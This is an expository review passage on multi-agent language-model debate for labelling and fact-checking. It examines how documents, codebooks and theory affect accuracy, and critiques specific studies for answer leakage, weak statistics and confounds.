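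Removing the new searches lowered PROClaim's accuracy by 7.5 points, or nine claims. This version also stopped after 3 rounds instead of 10 and lacked the adaptive stopping rule and the link between self-criticism and new queries, so the drop reflects all these changes together. The drop is also smaller than the variation between three runs of the full system, which scored 95.0%, 81.7% and 79.0%. The judges agreed more often without new searches (their average kappa rose from 0.47 to 0.60), even though they were right less often.

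GPT-5-mini, which argued for the plaintiff in PROClaim, answered once on its own and got five more claims right than PROClaim did. That difference could be chance, but PROClaim used about 211,000 tokens per claim without being more accurate. Chowdhury and colleagues argue that PROClaim's courtroom format leaves a record that people can inspect and makes the verdict less sensitive to how a prompt frames the question. Those could be reasons to use it, but the accuracy figures don't measure either benefit.

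The scoring rule would also be risky in ordinary fact-checking. If the judges find a case inconclusive, PROClaim counts the claim as "supported", by analogy with the presumption of innocence. A newsroom using this rule would endorse claims it had failed to verify.

### Removing the search or the debate

*MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests the effects of search and debate by removing each separately from a system that checks long answers written by language models. One agent splits an answer into individual claims, and three others, with roles such as critic and news author, label each claim true or false over two rounds. These three speak in turn and can search the web before answering in round 1. A majority vote gives the final label. The table shows F1 for "false", the label that invented statements should receive.

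| Version | BingCheck | FacToolQA |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Without the second round | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Without search | 0.57 | 0.48 |

Removing search lowered scores more than removing debate on both sets. The version without search keeps the full debate, so its loss shows how much the documents add. The version without debate removes only the second round, and because the agents speak in turn, later speakers may still have read earlier answers in the first round. It also used fewer model calls, so some of its loss could come from less computation. The sets contain only 42 and 56 false claims, so a few labels can change these scores noticeably.

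Ning and colleagues also compared three rules for when agents should search: when they felt unsure, every time before the first round, or before the second round only if they still disagreed. With GPT-4o, the F1 scores for "false" averaged 0.68 over five datasets under all three rules. The third rule did slightly worse overall because it ends the debate when all agents agree in round 1, even on a wrong label.

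In one of their examples, the adaptive rule would have stopped the debate before the agents corrected a mistake. All three agents first rejected a clumsily worded but true statement that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) and chickenpox vaccines contain live, weakened viruses. In round 2, one agent reversed its verdict on the grounds that it had been too strict about the wording, and the others followed.

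MAD-Fact's advantage over simpler checkers shrank with a stronger model. SAFE, an earlier method, also splits answers into claims and searches for evidence, but uses a single model to verify them. With GPT-4o-mini, F1 scores averaged over both labels and all five datasets were 0.76 for MAD-Fact and 0.73 for SAFE. With GPT-4o, they were 0.77 and 0.76.

Newer models have replaced all of those tested here, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and GPT-5-mini. A current model can probably recall more of the facts in these benchmarks and read a long set of passages more reliably, so a debate would have fewer errors to correct. It would still need documents to check claims about events after its training.

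## Do written definitions and theory help agents to apply labels?

The agents disagreed about whether "Anyone who parks across two spaces should be towed into the sea" is a threat because it was unclear whether the label "threat" covers violent jokes, not because any of them misread the post. No document about the world can settle that question the way an encyclopedia can settle which summit is farthest from Earth's centre.

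Many errors in content moderation, qualitative coding and argument analysis are of this kind. Definition grounding is meant to prevent them by giving agents texts that explain the labels. A codebook or policy lists the conditions for using each label, usually with examples and exclusions. A theory explains the distinction behind the labels, which helps with cases that no rule mentions. A taxonomy arranges labels in a hierarchy, so an agent can compare each one with its neighbours. For the parking post, a policy might exclude obvious jokes, a theory might define a threat by whether the writer commits to an act, and a taxonomy might place "threat" next to "incitement" and "violent humour".

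### Faults in the definition itself

People who write a codebook often learn its hardest distinctions by talking to one another, and they don't write all of them down. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) gives the example of a codebook for statements about European Union summits. Coders who had trained together reached an agreement of 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. Coders who, like a language model, had only the published codebook reached about 0.43.

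When a model's label differs from the answer key, Tai and Li distinguish four explanations, each with its own remedy.

| Explanation | What it would look like for the parking post | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The policy clearly excludes jokes, but the agent answers "threat" | Change the model or the prompt |
| Faulty wording | One clause excludes jokes and another includes any mention of violence | Reword the policy |
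| Faulty answer key | The key gives two nearly identical jokes different labels | Recheck the key |
| Missing rule | Nothing in the policy implies an answer for jokes | Have the people responsible decide |

They applied this scheme to two published codebooks, using a single Llama 3.3 70B model and no debate. The first codebook sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve types. Llama correctly labelled only 42% of the reports that belonged under "other" and put 30% of them under "assassination". The codebook defined assassination as deliberate targeting, but a second clause included any case where a body was found with bullet wounds or signs of torture, so any unexplained killing could count.

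Tai and Li added a condition that the report must indicate someone singled out the victim. They also gave "other" positive conditions, because its original entry mostly described what the label was not. On 1,045 new reports, the F1 score for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. The score for "riot" rose from 0.73 to 0.77 although they hadn't changed its entry, probably because fewer riots were labeled "other". The average over all twelve labels barely changed.

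They did not revise the definition of another label with a low score. Llama found only 46% of government attacks on civilians, but near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses had different labels in the answer key. Rewording the codebook to fit those labels might have raised the score without improving the definition.

In the summit codebook, one clause classified statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as purely descriptive, while another allowed a speaker to claim credit for future actions. Resolving this conflict raised macro F1 on 321 new statements from 0.651 to 0.679.

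A codebook revision that helps one model can harm another. Tai and Li revised the summit codebook further, based on the errors of a second model, Gemma 4. The revision raised Gemma's F1 score for the "credit-sharing" label by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029, and it lowered Llama's macro F1 by 0.035. There may therefore be no single wording that suits every model in a mixed panel.

A model may also ignore the definition and rely on the label's name, as several studies that Tai and Li cite have found. Researchers can test for this by replacing the names with codes such as L001 but keeping the definitions. If the scores change a lot, the model was relying on the names. The scores hardly changed on the summit codebook, but in the Pakistan codebook "other" was easier to apply with its name than with a code.

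### Giving a panel the theory behind the labels

Uberna, Wawer and colleagues (2026), in *On Theoretically-Driven LLM Agents for Multi-Dimensional Discourse Analysis*, tested grounding agents in definitions, with and without a group discussion. The agents had to decide what a speaker achieves by rephrasing a statement. The statements came from the 2016 US presidential debates and related Reddit discussions.

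Changing "Anderson Cooper is really doing a great job" to "Anderson Cooper is killing it" intensifies the point, while changing it to "Anderson Cooper is not bad at all" weakens it. A rephrasing can also add detail (specification) or broaden the point (generalisation). One more label covers other kinds of rephrasing, and another covers pairs that don't rephrase anything. The boundaries between labels are hard to infer from their names alone. The paper's example of generalisation changes "TRUMP is not answering the question" to "TRUMP never did answer the question", which many readers would take for intensification.

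The group had four agents, all running on GPT-5 mini. One specialist described how the two statements were related, a second argued for a label, and a third looked for weaknesses in the analysis. A broker called on them in sequence and chose the label after a fixed number of turns. In the version with theory, the specialists could search a small collection of academic texts on argumentation and rephrasing, and were instructed to base their analysis on it. The single-agent versions used the broker alone.

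| Macro F1 on 401 pairs | Without theory | With theory | Gain from theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Group | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Gain from the group | 0.11 | 0.13 | |

The main effect of theory is the average of its two gains, (0.27 + 0.29) / 2 = 0.28, and that of the group is (0.11 + 0.13) / 2 = 0.12. Theory therefore contributed more than twice as much as the group, and one agent with theory scored 0.16 higher than four agents without it.

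Theory raised the group's score by 0.29 and the single agent's by 0.27, and the interaction is the difference, 0.02. Uberna and colleagues take this as a sign that theory and discussion reinforce each other, but a difference this small is weak support for that claim. The result also depends on the scale, because in relative terms theory helped the single agent more, multiplying its score by 2.0 and the group's by only 1.8.

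Other figures in the paper suggest a larger interaction. The six category scores for the group without theory average 0.345, but the paper reports 0.38. Using 0.345 raises the interaction to about 0.05. The interaction is 0.08 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. But Uberna and colleagues give no confidence intervals. A proportion near 0.6 measured on 401 items has a standard error of about 0.024, and the interaction combines four scores with errors of roughly that size, so this experiment doesn't establish the claimed synergy, though it may exist.

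The gain from theory is far too large to be sampling error, so the main doubt is what it means. The two human annotators agreed with a kappa of only 0.36 overall, ranging from 0.48 for specification to 0.17 for "other". If chance agreement was about 0.2, they gave the same label to roughly half of the 464 pairs. Uberna and colleagues tested their systems on 401 of these pairs and don't explain why they left out the other 63. Even if the annotators disagreed on all 63, they would still have disagreed on about 170 of the 401. The paper doesn't describe how those pairs got a single correct label.

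One recorded error shows that the annotators' labels can be debatable. A speaker changed "Hillary Clinton is kicking Bernie Sanders' ass" to a statement that Clinton was winning the debate "despite Bernie Sanders". The agents called this an intensification, but the annotators had labeled it a weakening.

The collection of texts also included the studies that set out the annotators' own classification. Giving agents the scheme used to label the test pairs is a sensible use of a codebook, and the result suggests that it works. The result is weaker evidence that argumentation theory in general helps. Testing one version with only the classification and another with only the wider theory would separate the two effects. Anyone repeating the experiment should also check that the texts don't quote test pairs with their labels.

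The group's gain could also come from extra computation, since Uberna and colleagues didn't compare the group with a vote among several agents working separately, each with access to the theory. That comparison could change the conclusion about the group, because a single model with written definitions produced most of the gain that Baba and Chudziak got from debate.

### When the reference material contains the answer

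A system that checks product categories in an online shop gained even more from grounding. In *Adjudicator* (You and Paul, 2025), three agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash looked for errors in a set of 1,000 product titles, half of which had a wrong category. Each agent voted without reading the others' answers, so the system is a weighted vote, although the paper describes it as a debate. In the full version, one agent, the data analyst, received information from a graph of the shop's category hierarchy.

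| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Three agents, no graph | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Three agents with graph | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The graph supplies a distance between two categories, a and b. The program finds their lowest common ancestor, the most specific category that contains both, and adds up the steps from each one to it:

distance(a, b) = steps(a, ancestor) + steps(b, ancestor).

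Two categories directly under the same parent are 1 + 1 = 2 steps apart, and a category is 0 steps from itself.

The result depends on which two categories the program compares. The published algorithm takes the product text, the label to be checked and the true label, and calculates the distance between the two labels. This distance is always 0 if the label is correct and nearly always greater than 0 if it is wrong. The analyst must report an error whenever the distance is greater than 0, and its prompt also includes the correct category, described as the "Clean Category Path". The single agent and the version without the graph receive the category to be checked but not the correct one.

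This is answer leakage, which means that information about the correct answer reaches a system through its reference material. No language model is needed to exploit it here. A one-line program that reported an error whenever the distance exceeded 0 would find 485 of the 500 errors with no false alarms, for an F1 score of 2 × 1 × 0.97 / 1.97 = 0.985. The full system found 488 errors and scored 0.988. (In the other 15 errors, the right and wrong categories had the same name in different parts of the hierarchy, and the program compared only names.)

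The other two agents had no influence on the result. The system reports an error when the weighted votes total at least 2, and the analyst's vote alone has a weight of 2. The others' votes have weights of 1 and 0.5, so they cannot reach that total without the analyst.

The same arithmetic undermines the comparison with the version that lacks the graph. In the published code for that version, the analyst determines the outcome but has to judge the category without seeing the product.

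You and Paul describe their result as an upper limit for a clean, well-organised hierarchy and warn that messier data could lower it. The larger obstacle is that a shop checking its labels doesn't know the true category, so it can't calculate this distance. The experiment therefore can't show what grounding does when the answer is unknown. A fair version could have an agent propose a category from the product title alone and measure the distance from that proposal to the existing label, though the distance would be only as reliable as the proposal.

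A team can check its reference material for leakage by asking whether someone could have prepared it without knowing the labels of the test items. A shop's category hierarchy passes this check, but the distance from each product's label to its correct category does not.

### Agents with different definitions

In the panels described so far, every agent worked from the same definition, but organisations often define the same label differently. PREDICT, a hate-speech system from 2024, uses these differences by having agents argue from different guidelines. Suppose one guideline counts any use of a slur as hate speech and another requires an attack on a group. If someone uses a slur to describe themselves, an agent that correctly applies the first guideline should answer "hateful", and one that correctly applies the second should answer "not hateful".

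Debate can show which clause the two agents disagree over, but it can't establish which guideline is right. A judge that picks one label is in effect choosing a policy. That may help people who are drafting a policy or who need one system to work across datasets labelled under different rules. A platform that already has a policy would do better to give it to every agent.

In *Who Decides What Is Harmful?*, Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues (2026) let the definition of harmful content vary with the reader. Their system, PRISM, stores each user's tolerance for ten kinds of content, such as insults and violence. Agents with expertise in sociology, linguistics and psychology assess a post, and if they disagree, an agent that imitates the user can break the tie.

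The definition changes as the user flags posts. If a post's severity s is below the user's current threshold t, flagging it moves the threshold to

(1 − α)t + αs, where α = 0.1 + 0.2(1 − κ).

Here κ is the number of posts the user has rated divided by 100, capped at 1. After 50 ratings, α is 0.2, so flagging a post with severity 0.4 lowers the threshold from 0.6 to 0.56.

Gajewska and colleagues report that systems with user profiles had up to 32% higher accuracy than systems without them. The correct answer in this test is the user's own judgment, which a system without a profile has no way to learn. The result supports personal filters, but it doesn't help a moderator who must decide whether to remove a post for everyone.

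### Codebook length and unresolved arguments

More guidance doesn't necessarily help agents apply labels better. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, Kim and Mitchell (2026) had two GPT-4o-mini agents apply 20 codes to material from education, law, sociology and medicine, with 500 excerpts per code. The agents marked each code "present", "absent" or "undecidable". They discussed conflicting cases for up to three rounds and wrote a new rule whenever they agreed. Then they coded everything again with the discussions and new rules in their prompts.

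The agents' kappa exceeded 0.85 on every code, but their F1 scores averaged only 0.68 and fell as low as 0.31, so they often agreed on a label that the human coders had not chosen.

Codes with shorter entries had higher accuracy. Kim and Mitchell suggest that models lose track of relevant details in long prompts, but they also warn that simple codes need fewer words. Their example of a short entry is the ban on torture in the European Convention on Human Rights, and their example of a long one is the right to a fair trial, which has many more parts. They measured complexity by specialised vocabulary and ambiguous words and found no significant effect. But with only 20 entries, it is difficult to separate the effect of length from other differences between codes. Shortening an entry and testing the same code again would be more convincing.

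The study also reports that accuracy in the second round of coding was higher for codes whose discussions ran longer and ended in agreement less often, and even for codes where fewer conflicts ended in the correct answer. Kim and Mitchell think that arguing over borderline cases clarifies the limits of a code, and they recommend prompting agents to disagree when a task is ambiguous.

Another possible explanation is that when a code is easy, the agents agree on nearly everything, and only the hardest cases are left to discuss. Such a code would have high accuracy and a low share of resolved conflicts even if the discussions achieved nothing. When Kim and Mitchell measured the improvement in accuracy instead of its final level, they found less improvement for codes on which the agents still gave conflicting labels after the discussions, which fits this explanation better. They didn't vary the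 amount of disagreement experimentally, so neither result shows that more disagreement would help.

### Using disagreement to repair definitions

Disagreement can still show the people who write the definitions which passages are unclear. The simplest approach is to let the agents write the missing rules. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) describes a debate system for checking summaries in which agents state the guidelines behind their labels. The program adds a guideline to a shared list if the label is correct, or adds its opposite if the label is wrong. This continues until no new guidelines appear.

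The method needs known answers, and an agent can reach a correct label through a bad rule. For example, it could label the parking post "no threat" because "posts about parking are never threats", and the system would add that rule to its list. Some of the guidelines the system produced did lead to wrong labels.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, asked people to supply the rules instead. Two education experts had spent six months developing a codebook of 29 tutoring moves. He and colleagues went back to its first version and had six models from different companies apply it to 6,595 remarks by tutors. The models didn't debate. For each remark, the program measured their disagreement as

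D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n,

where p is the share of models that chose a given label, the sum runs over the labels chosen, and n is the number of models. D is 0 if all six agree, 0.39 if they split three to three, and 1 if they all choose different labels.

The researchers then used the disputed remarks to revise the codebook in four ways. In the first, a model, GPT 5.6 Sol, revised it without help. In the second, the experts edited the model's proposed revisions. In the other two, the model rewrote the codebook using what the experts wrote when they either answered its questions or labelled disputed remarks and explained their labels. The table gives the six models' combined accuracy with each codebook on 4,032 other remarks.

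| Codebook | Accuracy | Time per expert |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 53.4% | |
| Revised by a model alone | 53.1% | none |
| Model's revisions, edited by experts (best version) | 53.7% | 0.9 hours |
| Revised from experts' answers to questions (best version) | 60.5% | 3.0 hours |
| Revised from experts' labels and reasons | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
| Experts' final version after six months | 57.8% | about 300 hours |

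The model alone produced no improvement, presumably because disagreement shows that a boundary is unclear but not where it should be. The experts' labels and reasons showed where to draw it, and the gain was largest where the models had disagreed most. On the ten most disputed labels, weighted F1 rose from 0.30 to 0.57, compared with 0.43 for the experts' final version.

The same two experts had already finished the six-month project when they explained their labels, and their explanations drew on what they had learned from it, so the three hours don't replace the 300. The 300 hours also included labelling the test data. Part of the revised codebook's lead over the final codebook may come from the wording, since a model wrote the revised one and people wrote the final one. He and colleagues also didn't give the experts randomly chosen remarks for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show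 how much the focus on disputed cases contributed. The experiment does avoid answer leakage, because the model that revised the codebook never saw the test sessions or their labels.

Disputed cases are at least a sensible place to look, because models in one study disagreed more on texts that also divided people. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models and three human coders, using 100 texts from each study. They measured disagreement between models as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered "yes", so the measure is 0 when the models are unanimous and 0.5 when they are evenly split. In the seven studies with better human agreement, model disagreement averaged 0.075 on texts where the three coders agreed and 0.250, close to an eleven-to-two split,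 on texts where they didn't. In the other seven studies, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

They then rewrote one codebook, for a task about whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics. The new version had clearer definitions, explicit exclusions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement between the human coders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The coders were the paper's three authors, who had written the revision and were coding the same texts again, so some of this rise could reflect a shared understanding that isn't written in the codebook. But most of the recent models also agreed with the coders more than before, and the models had only the written codebook. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

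Higher agreement doesn't prove the definition is better. A rule to answer "no" in every unclear case would make coders agree more, but it could exclude texts that belong in the category. Nakamura and colleagues argue that some texts have no single right label even under a good codebook, and they suggest reporting a range. Suppose 30 of 100 posts are clearly threats, 60 clearly aren't, and 10 could reasonably be labeled either way. The share of threats is between 30% and 40%. If the agents in a debate all agreed on how to label those 10 posts, the result would be a single figure that hides the range.

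## Does grounding reduce hallucination and drift, and when does it fail?

Documents and codebooks often make labels more accurate. This gain doesn't imply the two other benefits that people who recommend grounding usually claim, which are fewer unsupported statements and agents that stay on task from round to round.

Suppose five agents label 100 claims without documents. They get 60 right and write 2,000 statements, 10% of which are unsupported. With documents, they get 75 right and write 4,000 statements, 6% of which are unsupported. Accuracy rises and the rate of unsupported statements falls, but their number rises from 200 to 240. The agents might also have drifted, settling every label in round 1 and spending the later rounds arguing about which encyclopedia is better, and the accuracy figure wouldn't show it.

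### Right labels with unsupported reasons

Few experiments compare the number of unsupported statements in debates with and without documents. Du and colleagues checked the facts in biographies their agents wrote, but the agents had no documents. Tool-MAD scores every answer for faithfulness, but the test of those scores measured their effect on the labels rather than on the number of unsupported statements.

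In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), three agents judged whether a set of sources supported a text, and automated measures scored 3,000 of their explanations. Whether the verdict was correct had a correlation of only −0.05 with the explanation's hallucination rate and 0.16 with its faithfulness. Errors in the automated measures weaken any correlation, but these figures don't support using accuracy as a stand-in for well-supported explanations.

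### Staying on task over rounds

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* compares panels that answered the same questions with and without retrieval. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, the share of debates that ended in a wrong answer fell from 74.6% to 36.4% with retrieval. Premature agreement and persistent misreadings of the question also became less common. Increasing the panel from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures.

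This is not direct evidence that documents reduce drift, because the count includes an error only if the debate also ended with a wrong answer. Retrieval roughly halved the number of wrong answers, so it would have roughly halved these errors even if the agents had drifted just as often. Among debates that still failed, errors of consensus made up a larger share when agents had tools.

Agents can also ignore or lose evidence they already have. After agreeing too early, they ignored a tool's result in 11.6% of debates, 2.8 times the rate in comparable debates without early agreement. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) measures how many of the facts supplied at the start agents retain during the discussion. In debates about ethics cases, a GPT-4.1 panel held all of the critical facts before the debate, but only 79% after one exchange, 60% after two and 47% after three. The share retained by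 the average agent fell from 96% to 18%. On news items, the panel retained 32% after three exchanges.

Some of this loss may be harmless, since an agent can stop repeating a fact that nobody disputes. The loss becomes a problem when later prompts contain only the previous round's messages, because agents can no longer see facts that those messages omit. Including the source passages in every round's prompt is a simple precaution.

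*Decoupling Thought from Speech* (Masłowski and Chudziak, 2026) is the study most directly concerned with drift under grounding. It simulated crisis policy debates in which three agents argued about emergencies such as a blackout, each from its own written doctrine. The program interrupted the debates with shocks, including lost information and forced trade-offs. In the full version, an agent privately predicted its opponents' next attack, looked up its doctrine and wrote a plan. It then spoke from the plan without consulting the doctrine again.

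| Version | Average quality score | Severe drops after a shock, in 90 debates |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine looked up when speaking, no plan | 0.69 | 75 |
| Private plan made without the doctrine | 0.69 | 72 |
| Private plan made with the doctrine | 0.82 | 4 |

A severe drop is a fall of at least 0.20 in the score a judge model gives. The judge's scores correlated only weakly with people's judgments on a separate set of 200 arguments (0.38), but noise that affects every version alike would not easily explain a change from 75 to 4.

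However, agents in the baseline also retrieved doctrine when they spoke, so the experiment doesn't compare grounding with no grounding. It mostly shows that it matters where the doctrine enters the process.

Masłowski and Chudziak also report less semantic looping, meaning that agents repeated themselves less. Their index is

D = repetition − interaction,

with both parts put on a common scale, so a higher value means more looping. The full version started 1.09 *above* the baseline and then fell by 0.36 per turn relative to it. If turns count from zero, the two lines cross after about three turns, so the agents looped more at first and less later. Masłowski and Chudziak read the high starting value as a sign of attachment to doctrine, which doesn't fit their own formula. The full version's lead in judged quality also narrowed over the debate, by 0.05 to 0.06 per turn.

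These results apply only loosely to classification. The simulation has no correct answers and rewards an agent for holding its assigned position, whereas an agent with a wrong label should give it up. The closest parallel in classification is a label whose meaning shifts during the debate. An agent that looks up the policy's definition of "threat" before each reply may be less likely to stretch the word to cover a joke about parking. Having the agent relabel a few settled items before and after the debate would test this.

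### Three agents with the same evidence

Ji's main experiment asks whether discussion helps agents to check a text against its sources, which is how developers look for hallucinations in other models' output. A sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert, all running on GPT-5.5 Chat, read the same claim and the same evidence. They answer "grounded", "not grounded" or abstain, read one another's arguments, and answer again. A program then applies these rules in order:

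1. If the item has a structural problem, return an early verdict.
2. If at least two agents answer "grounded", return "grounded".
3. If at least two answer "not grounded", return "not grounded".
4. If the item can't be judged, return "unjudgeable".
5. If the vote is split and the sceptic objects, return "not grounded".
6. Otherwise abstain.

The sceptic's veto can decide an item only when no label has two votes, for example when the expert abstains and the other two disagree. If the advocate and the expert both answer "grounded", rule 2 decides the verdict before the veto applies. These two also tended to be wrong on the same items (correlation 0.86 overall), so a mistake they shared often decided the verdict.

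The test used 1,950 items from six benchmarks, half grounded and half not. Each item went through all six speaking orders. The reference was a single agent running on GPT-5 mini, a different model.

| Benchmark | Single GPT-5 mini | GPT-5.5 panel | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC (small edits to Wikipedia facts) | 76.8% | 85.3% | +8.5 (4.5 to 12.4) |
| Composed (four claims, all must hold) | 48.5% | 50.5% | +2.0 (0.8 to 3.5) |
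| RAGTruth (answers written from documents) | 63.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 (−0.2 to 4.2) |
| HaluEval (invented answers) | 82.4% | 82.9% | +0.5 (−1.9 to 2.9) |
| WiCE (Wikipedia claims) | 82.8% | 80.9% | −2.0 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 81.3% | 76.9% | −4.4 (−6.9 to −2.0) |

The gain on Composed is statistically reliable but has no practical use. Guessing would score 50% on these balanced sets. The panel recognised 3.8% of the grounded items and the single agent 0.2%, so both answered "not grounded" nearly every time.

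The panel and the reference run on different models, so the table can't show whether debate helps or harms. The gain on VitaminC could come entirely from GPT-5.5 Chat being better at that task, and debate could even have lowered the panel's score. The loss on SciFact is equally ambiguous. Ji acknowledges this and calls for a comparison with a single GPT-5.5 Chat agent. Applying the same rules to the panel's own round 1 answers would isolate the effect of debate with less work.

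On three of the benchmarks, the paper also compares the panel with a reasoning model. It reports that the panel scored lower on all three, by 2.3 points on WiCE, 2.3 on RAGTruth and 1.3 on VitaminC. These differences don't match the scores in the main comparison, where the reasoning model scored 73.4%, 62.4% and 90.9%. By those scores, the panel was 7.5 points higher on WiCE, 3.4 higher on RAGTruth and 5.6 lower on VitaminC. The paper doesn't explain the mismatch, so the reported differences are weak evidence against debate.

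In one test that held the model fixed, agents scored 83.6% on WiCE when they could see the previous round and 78.8% when they could not. This is the study's best evidence that reading the other arguments helped, though it comes from one benchmark and has no confidence interval. Changing the speaking order also moved the panel's SciFact score between 73.2% and 81.2%, a range wider than the panel's difference from the reference.

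### New arguments or a new threshold?

Ji argues that discussion mostly changed how readily the panel accepted a claim, rather than adding information about the evidence. One would expect this from agents that start with identical material, since they have no new facts to give one another. A program measured the novelty of each second-round argument as its distance in meaning from everything said in round 1, where 0 is a repetition. The median was 0.07. Such measures can miss a decisive detail, since changing one date barely alters a paragraph's meaning, but most second-round arguments evidently repeated earlier points.

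The changes in recall also fit a shift in threshold on some benchmarks. On VitaminC, the panel's recall was 18.0 points higher than the reference's for grounded items and 1.1 points lower for ungrounded ones. On RAGTruth, it was 6.7 points lower for grounded items and 10.7 points higher for ungrounded ones. On SciFact, it was lower for both, which a shift in threshold can't explain. The mismatch between models also affects these comparisons.

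A shift of this kind affects accuracy differently on real data, where the labels are rarely balanced. RAGTruth's gain of 2.0 points is the average of a 6.7-point loss on grounded texts and a 10.7-point gain on ungrounded ones. If 90% of the texts were grounded, the same shift would lower accuracy by about 5 points (0.9 × (−6.7) + 0.1 × 10.7 ≈ −5.0).

The agents' confidence was little help in finding the errors. After the second round, it correlated at only 0.10 with being correct, but at 0.69 with the same agent's earlier confidence. Answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 or above were right about 58% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those between 0.6 and 0.7.

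Ji then tried to fix the panel by having an optimiser rewrite the agents' prompts. On 120 new items, the original prompts scored 53.3% and the best of seven alternatives scored 59.2%. With the best prompts, the panel got seven more items right, all ones on which the original panel had abstained, and lost none that the original had got right. The gain isn't statistically significant after correcting for the seven alternatives tested, although a second set of 120 items showed a similar gain.

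The panel misclassified 49 of the 120 items under every prompt, so no vote among the prompt versions could have exceeded 59.2% accuracy. Forty of the 49 were grounded claims that the panel rejected, two thirds of the 60 grounded claims in the set.

That failure rate may not be typical. The 120 items came in equal numbers from the six benchmarks, on which the panel averages 73.7% in the main experiment. The 53.3% score is too far below that average to be chance, and Ji doesn't explain the gap. Some of the 49 items may also have debatable labels. The result is still a reason not to expect better-worded roles to fix errors that all the agents share.

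### When some agents have read something false

Grounding relies on the material being true. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied panels of honest agents, some of which had read a false passage, in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*. Three open-weight models answered commonsense, factual and moral questions. For each question, a language model wrote a passage pointing to a wrong answer, and none, one, two or all three of the agents received it.

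The control was a vote among three independent samples, with the same number exposed to the passage as in the debate. Without it, debate would get credit for robustness that comes only from the other agents outvoting a misled one. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time normally and 20% of the time after reading the passage. A vote among three is right 90% of the time if none has read it, 70% if one has, 30% if two have and 10% if all have.

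| Agents given the false passage | Debate compared with the equally exposed vote |
|---|---|
| None | No clear difference in 16 of 18 comparisons |
| One of three | Never significantly better; 7 to 12 points worse on moral questions |
| Two or three of three | Up to 24 points better for two models; mixed for Llama 3.3, which was 7 points worse on commonsense questions |

The 18 comparisons in the first row include both panels that ended with a vote and panels that ended by consensus. The loss of 7 to 12 points and the gain of up to 24 are for votes alone. Discussion helped only when most of the panel was misled, which is also when a vote does worst, and even then it didn't recover the full loss. When all three agents had read the passage, the debates still ended 16 to 45 points below a single agent that hadn't read it.

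Misled agents disagreed more often, which gave other agents more chances to switch to their answers. But once an uninformed agent disagreed with a misled one, it adopted that agent's answer no more often than it adopted another dissenter's. Other agents also adopted the false answer more often when the agent holding it spoke last (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%).

If agents share a pool of retrieved documents, one bad page reaches all of them, which is the worst case in the table. Giving each agent separate sources may confine the page to one agent, but discussion can then spread its error to the others. A plain vote without discussion would contain the error better. The experiment is harsher than ordinary retrieval because the false passage was the only outside material an agent had, and the debates used passages that two judge models had confirmed as misleading.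 On the moral and commonsense questions, passages without that confirmation did a third to a seventh as much harm to a single agent.

The simplest defence, a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable, worked best. It raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting when all agents had read the false passage, and it did not significantly lower accuracy when the passage was true. Adding a verifier agent that listed unsupported claims before the vote never raised accuracy, and for two models it lowered accuracy on moral questions by 7 to 8 points. Becker and colleagues point out that the verifier gave its list only after the other agents had stated their answers.

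### One document per agent

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces MADAM-RAG, which gives each retrieved document its own agent so that one document can't dominate the others. Each agent answers from its document alone. An aggregator model then summarises the answers, and the agents may revise theirs after reading the summary, for up to three rounds.

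Documents can conflict because the question is ambiguous or because one of them is wrong, and the system has to handle these cases differently. If the question is when Michael Jordan was born, one document may give 1963 for the basketball player and another 1956 for the professor, and the reply should include both. A third may give 1998, which is false. A reply counts as correct only if it contains every valid answer and no false one. The table shows how the score changes when MADAM-RAG replaces a single prompt containing all the documents.

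| Documents | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some false | 27.3 → 43.1 | 38.5 → 57.7 | 21.0 → 38.5 |
| Several valid answers | 54.2 → 58.2 | 41.2 → 52.7 | 51.5 → 63.0 |
| Several valid answers, plus false and irrelevant documents | 32.6 → 34.4 | 20.6 → 26.4 | 25.0 → 28.0 |

MADAM-RAG scored higher in every comparison, most clearly on the set with false documents. On that set, GPT-4o-mini scored 31.0 with no documents, which was better than it did with all of them in one prompt. The gain was smaller on the mixed set, where the problems occur together. With Llama, MADAM-RAG led there by 1.8 points, or nine of 500 questions.

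Most of the improvement against false documents seems to come before the agents react to one another. With Llama, separate readings and the aggregator reached 37.8 after one round, and two more rounds added 5.3 points. The method also uses far more computation. Three rounds take about 20 model calls on the mixed set, which averages 5.5 documents, compared with one call for the single prompt.

Separate readers helped preserve valid answers that few documents supported. When one valid answer had a single document and the other had up to three, the single prompt increasingly dropped the rarer answer, while MADAM-RAG dropped it less often. MADAM-RAG was less effective against false documents. Adding one to three of them beside two correct ones cut the single prompt's score by 46%, and MADAM-RAG's score also fell but remained higher.

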